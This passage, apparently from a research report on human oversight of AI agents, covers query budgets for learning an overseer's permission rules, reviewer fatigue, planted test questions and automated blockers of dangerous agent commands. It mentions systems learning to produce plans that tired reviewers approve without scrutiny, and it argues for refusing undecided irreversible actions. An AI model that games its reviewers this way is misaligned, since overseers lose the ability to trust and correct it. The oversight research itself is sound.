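The audit adds 541 answers in each case. The second row is a worst case, and an overseer with a simple rule needs to give far fewer answers. If the overseer forbids only sending personal data outside the firm, Gainanov's method from Section 3 finds the rule and the limit in 20 questions, or 180 answers when asking each one nine times. A designer who doubts the secret-list assumption could start with that method and stop if the number of questions grows too large.

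For the third change, suppose the overseer misjudges a tenth of the questions and gives the same wrong answer every time the system asks them. The chance that all 17 answers are right is then 17%, whether the system asks each question once or 100 times. The audit does not help much either, since the same person brings the same misunderstandings to it.

A second person might help. If a colleague also misjudges a tenth of the questions, independently of the first person, the two will disagree on about three of the 17. If they can settle those correctly by checking the facts, only the mistakes they share will remain, and there is a 16% chance of at least one. Adding a third person lowers that chance to 1.7%, but the three then have to give 51 answers in total and discuss four or five disagreements. Colleagues who had the same training may share more mistakes than this.

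They may also have different standards. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) had an AI model play three different reviewers and label 125 actions of coding agents in each role. The reviewers agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe, and the cautious one called 45 safe. Human colleagues may differ less, but if they differ in this way, a second person gives the system a second standard instead of correcting the first person's errors, and somebody has to choose between the two.

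### Dividing the questions into sessions

Few people could answer 660 questions attentively in one sitting. A reasonable session is 50 questions, or about eight minutes, because testers in the Anthropic experiment described in Section 9 refused far fewer dangerous commands after 50 or more prompts. The published figures do not show when the decline begins, and the testers were clicking through mostly routine commands, so 50 is only a rough guide.

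Evidence from other jobs suggests that people can often concentrate for longer. European rules require airport security staff to stop inspecting X-ray images after 20 minutes, a limit that apparently comes from laboratory research on other tasks. In *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023) let 22 screeners at an international airport continue for up to an hour. The screeners detected test images of weapons and other threats just as well later in a session, unless they had to work fast. Buser and colleagues suggest considering a limit of 30 or 40 minutes. They also cite a study in which the detection rate of screeners who inspected more than 5.4 images a minute fell from 94% to 87% after half an hour. An overseer who takes ten seconds per answer exceeds that pace, at six answers a minute.

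In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) analysed how 360 experts read the mammograms of more than a million women and found no decline in performance. Across 200 consecutive cases without a 20-minute break, the experts detected cancer at the same rate and raised fewer false alarms. But they were specialists who chose their own pace and breaks, and a missed cancer matters more to them than a permission prompt does to most office workers.

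Annotators for *BanglaMemeX* (2026), a collection of 3,000 labelled memes, reported losing concentration beyond 40 to 50 memes a day, even with a 10 to 15 minute break after every 45 to 50 minutes of work. Each meme took them several minutes, so that number does not apply to quick yes/no answers.

Five of the 50 questions in each session should be planted questions about actions the overseer has clearly forbidden. An overseer who catches 90% of these will miss two or more in about 8% of sessions, while one who catches half will miss two or more in 81%. Only the other 45 questions count towards the budget, so 660 answers take 15 sessions, or eight working days at two sessions a day. If the overseer can stay attentive for 20 minutes, six sessions are enough.

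At 50 questions a session, the class of rules in which risk only adds up would take 148 sessions, including the audit, or about 15 weeks. The class of all rules would take 356 sessions, or about 36 weeks, and the overseer might well have changed their mind by then.

### Signs that the budget is failing

The ten single-attribute answers cannot contradict one another, so under the secret-list assumption the version space can become empty only during the audit. This would happen if the overseer had approved an action that only spends money and one that only uses personal data, but then rejected an action that does both. The system should first repeat those three questions, which adds only three queries. If the answers stand, the secret-list assumption is wrong. The system can then move to the wider class in which added risk never makes an action allowed, keep all its earlier answers, and ask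 before every action until it has found the forbidden combinations.

Another sign is that repeated answers keep disagreeing about one attribute. A single 4–3 split is not alarming, because at an error rate of 0.1 there is a 36% chance of at least one among 17 questions. If seven more answers about the same attribute are also closely split, the attribute probably covers some actions that the overseer allows and some that they forbid. This seems to be common with broad categories. Before Yan's participants set their standing rules, they judged two examples from each category, and in 66 of 140 cases their two answers differed. The remedy is to split the attribute, for example into staff data and client data, and ask about each part seven times, which adds 14 answers.

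An approval rate close to 100% may mean that the assistant proposes only good actions or that the overseer has stopped reading. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, suggest watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same. Long runs of identical answers are a similar warning sign. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), the average run of identical labels grew from about 1.5 to between 1.7 and 1.9 over seven batches, and long runs became more common in the batches where agreement between annotators fell most.

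Speeding up is weak evidence that an overseer is making more mistakes, since the mammogram experts went from 74 seconds per case to 55 without missing more cancers. The planted questions test for mistakes more directly. If the overseer misses two in a session, the system should end the session and discard the overseer's answers from it. Mitchell and colleagues recommend a break, a change of task or retraining. They also warn that planted questions are a form of workplace surveillance, and that an employer could use the results to judge staff.

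Finally, the flaws that an audit finds may all involve one kind of action. Suppose three confirmed flaws all involve outside suppliers, and actions involving suppliers make up a tenth of what the assistant does. The probability of this happening by chance is one in 1,000. The description probably lacks an attribute that matters for suppliers, such as whether the firm has a contract with them. Asking about the new attribute takes only seven answers, but the system then needs a fresh audit of 541 answers, because it used the old audit to choose the new rule. The system can see such a pattern only if it finishes the first audit instead of stopping at the first flaw.

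### Actions that are still undecided

Some actions are still undecided when the budget runs out, because the remaining rules classify them differently or because they involve a new tool. The assistant can refuse them, ask each time, or carry them out if they are reversible.

Suppose a permitted action is worth 1 point, an interruption subtracts 0.1, and the overseer forbids a tenth of the undecided actions. A forbidden action takes 2 points to put right if it is reversible, and does 100 points of damage if it is not. Suppose also that the overseer answers like the participants in Yan's study who judged every action. They approved 40% of the actions that went beyond their request and refused 6% of the necessary ones.

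| Response | Average cost, reversible action | Average cost, irreversible action |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Ask | 0.2 | 4.2 |
| Carry it out | 0.2 | 10 |

With these figures, the assistant should refuse undecided actions that are irreversible and carry out the rest. For irreversible actions, asking is better than refusing only if the damage is less than about 19 times the value of the action. This comparison doesn't count the benefit of asking in later cases, which a standing answer would also settle.

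An answer given in the middle of a task may also be less careful than one given beforehand. Yan's participants had said "never" to certain actions before the simulated day began, but when 56 of those actions came up as prompts, they approved 24. If the overseer has already refused an action, the assistant should not ask again just because the action has become convenient.

For reversible actions, Yan proposes a short countdown during which the user can cancel, followed by a chance to undo. This works only if somebody notices the mistake and undoing the action also undoes the harm. For example, the assistant can withdraw a link to a client's file, but the wrong person may already have read the file.

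Anthropic's automated check for its programming agent follows a similar policy. It is meant to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's environment. When it blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent returns to manual approval. In Anthropic's experiment, the check stopped 89% of the dangerous commands.

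### Asking in advance and learning from approvals

The user could answer many of these questions before the assistant starts work. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* proposes "structured intent elicitation", in which a language model asks targeted questions when the user sets a task, such as whether the agent may open files outside the project folder. Ordinary software then enforces the answers. The ten attribute questions would fit this format well. The paper also suggests that a model look for ambiguities in the task description, so that the user can resolve them while still thinking about the task. Another proposal is a library of ready-made policies, such as "read-only file access", for users to choose from and adjust. In query-learning terms, the library is a small hypothesis class that the user can read.

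Another proposal is to learn from past approvals. An "always allow" button permanently approves one type of action, whereas a learned preference could extend to similar actions and fade over time. Fading would be unusual, since only two of the 21 working agent systems in the paper's survey let users narrow permissions at all after granting them. The paper does not test any of these proposals with users.

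Approval histories require no new queries, but they contain little information. At the rate estimated in Section 9 for Anthropic's testers early in a session, it would take about 400 approvals and refusals to supply 17 bits. Mitchell and colleagues add that a system trained on approvals from tired reviewers may learn to produce plans that are easy to approve without careful review, which would make later approvals even less informative.

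*Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a programming agent that already learns this way. The agent keeps fixed prohibitions separate from what it learns, so no number of approvals can override them. For everything else, it uses 13 features, such as the size of a change and the number of earlier refusals, to estimate whether it should go ahead silently, go ahead and mention the action in a summary, or ask. The developer can revoke one learned permission without losing the others.

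Shukla and colleagues ran a small test with 11 changes to a program. They gave the agent an invented history of 20 decisions by a cautious developer, replayed three times. The agent asked about all four changes that a separate AI model considered worth checking, and about two others. With a permissive developer's history, it still asked four unnecessary questions, partly because its design requires a check on some changes however much the developer trusts it.
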